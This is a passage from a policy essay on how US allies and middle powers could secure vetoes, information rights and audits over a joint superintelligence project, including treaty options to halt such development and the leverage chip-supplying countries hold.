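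The other way to avoid relying on the United States is to prevent superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to outsiders and importing AI services from them. Penalties for dangerous research would rise in agreed steps to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence.

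The population requirement would be harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have more than a fifth of the world's output but only about 9 percent of its people, so they would need a country such as India to join them. They would also have to move early, because a superpower that believed it was close to total victory might accept almost any economic loss.

MIRI, a research group that favours halting superintelligence, argues that not every country would need to join a halt if the coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The allies control much of this, but American companies design most of the leading chips and run much of the cloud.

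Leicht thinks it would be nearly impossible to get the United States to agree to a pause, because its whole strategy is a bet on AGI while China is catching up in other ways. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a moratorium can still be in a state's own interest. The outcome depends on factors including each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and the level of uncertainty. An American government that came to see racing as a bad bet might therefore agree to stop even if it had no concern for its allies.

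In the illustrative model, preventing the project gives an ally a payoff of zero. That is better than −55 but worse than 39.5, so prevention appeals mainly to governments that already think the risk is high. They would also have to consider that the United States could respond to a failed attempt by imposing tariffs or reducing its military protection.

### The price of a say

One drawback of giving allies a say is delay. Suppose each approval takes three weeks and the project needs six a year. If work stops during every wait, the project loses 18 weeks, more than a third of the year. Allied experts working alongside the developers could shorten the delay.

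Giving more people access to secrets also creates more ways for those secrets to leak. Belfield thinks allies could meet American security standards, because they already share highly sensitive intelligence with the United States. But strict secrecy could undermine the purpose of a vote, as it did when Churchill kept the atomic bomb secret from his Cabinet.

A veto protects an ally only if deadlock stops the work. Stopping the project is not enough if the lead state can continue with its own companies in other data centres, so a useful veto would also have to cover comparable work outside the project, at least by the lead state.

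A rule that stops work whenever members deadlock also has dangers. One government could halt safety research to win a trade dispute, and a rival state would need to bribe or threaten only the weakest member to stop the project. An agreement could limit these dangers by letting safety testing and repairs continue during a deadlock while blocking the training of more powerful systems.

Finally, an ally that votes shares the blame for what it approves. Its citizens will ask why it approved a system that caused a disaster, and the victim of an attack it approved may retaliate against it. Some governments might prefer to learn about American military plans without voting on them.

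### Matching rights to decisions

Given these drawbacks, an ally has little reason to demand a veto over every decision. A sensible test is whether it could limit or undo the harm from a bad one. If it could, a right to information may be enough. If the harm would be serious but reversible, the ally needs to be consulted early enough to run its own tests and change American minds. A veto is justified when the harm would be irreversible and the ally could do nothing to avoid it.

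| Decision | Right that fits | If the partners disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing, research methods, routine training runs | Information | Work continues |
| Dividing computing time and profits | A fixed share, with audits and a neutral arbitrator | The agreed share stays in force |
| Ordinary releases and rules for the model's behaviour | Consultation, plus a right to refuse use at home | The lead state decides for everyone else |
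| Training beyond an agreed danger level, or letting a model build its successor with little human help | Veto | Training does not start |
| Publishing model weights | Veto | The weights stay secret |
| Military use | Veto over use from the ally's territory, consultation on the rest | Use from that territory does not go ahead |

Publishing model weights is the clearest case for a veto, because nobody can recall every copy. The case is weaker for an ordinary release through the project's own servers, because the project can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

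A veto over the start of a training run does not help an ally if the danger appears halfway through. The partners could solve this by making each approval expire after, say, two weeks of training. The project would then need the allies' consent again to continue, so an ally could stop the run by withholding it.

The row on military use is a compromise that many allies would dislike, because a war started by an American system in Nevada could harm them just as one started by a system in Norway could. But Washington is unlikely to let another government decide when American forces may act. A veto limited to an ally's own territory seems more achievable, given Britain's 1951 agreement with the United States on the use of bases in Britain.

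The lead state will also want emergency powers. Allies could accept a power to shut a system down, since a shutdown cannot release a dangerous model. But an emergency power to start a training run would let the lead state bypass the veto when allies needed it most.

### Why both rights depend on information

An ally with only a share of use has to know the total use from which its share is calculated. It may receive exactly 10 percent of the recorded computing time while the lead state runs its best model on computers it has left out of the accounts. Auditors therefore need to see the lead state's use as well as the ally's.

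Belfield notes that a joint project would have to share some information internally about the timing, length, computing use and training data of a large training run. He also expects risk assessments before training and tests before deployment. This would make it harder for the lead state to hide a run, whether or not the allies could vote to block it.

Patell and Guest argue that an outsider would need to verify both that the known AI systems cannot or will not do certain harmful things and that there are no unknown systems. Tests can help with known systems, but only inspectors who track large numbers of chips could rule out a secret data centre.

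Even a good test covers only the version tested. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An allied scientist might find a model safe on Monday, and an American agency could be using an altered copy by Friday. The allies would need to check which version was running and, ideally, have staff at the site.

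### Allies with chips and allies without

An accident might be equally deadly in the Netherlands and New Zealand, so both have the same reason to want a say. The Netherlands is more likely to get one, because the United States can't easily do without Dutch chipmaking machines. The Bennett School (2026) observes more generally that middle powers hold different positions in the AI supply chain and have different kinds of leverage.

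Countries that supply scarce inputs should probably concentrate on decision rights, because they can withhold those inputs if the United States ignores a vote. They could deliver machines or memory chips in stages and make each delivery conditional on the allies keeping their right to approve dangerous training. If they accepted a larger share of profit instead, they might give up their leverage before finding out whether the United States would pay.

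The leverage of chip-supplying allies already has limits. Brookings notes that US export rules reach some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so Washington might contest who controls that equipment. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces for protection against China. Belfield expects the supply chain to stay concentrated for the foreseeable future, but Leicht warns that the United States has an incentive to rebuild this industry at home. An ally that expects this to happen should bargain sooner.

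An ally with little to withhold from the project would struggle to enforce a veto. It might do better to ask for access to models, a copy it can run on its own territory, and places for its scientists on the testing teams. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain, though that takes years.

The two groups could also bargain together. Countries without scarce inputs could contribute money, electricity and research staff, and support the chip suppliers if Washington retaliated. In return, the chip suppliers would insist on a veto that any four allies could use, not one reserved for themselves. But Washington might offer Japan or the Netherlands a better deal to abandon the others. Each would be tempted to accept, particularly if it thought the chance of disaster was closer to 1 percent than to 10.
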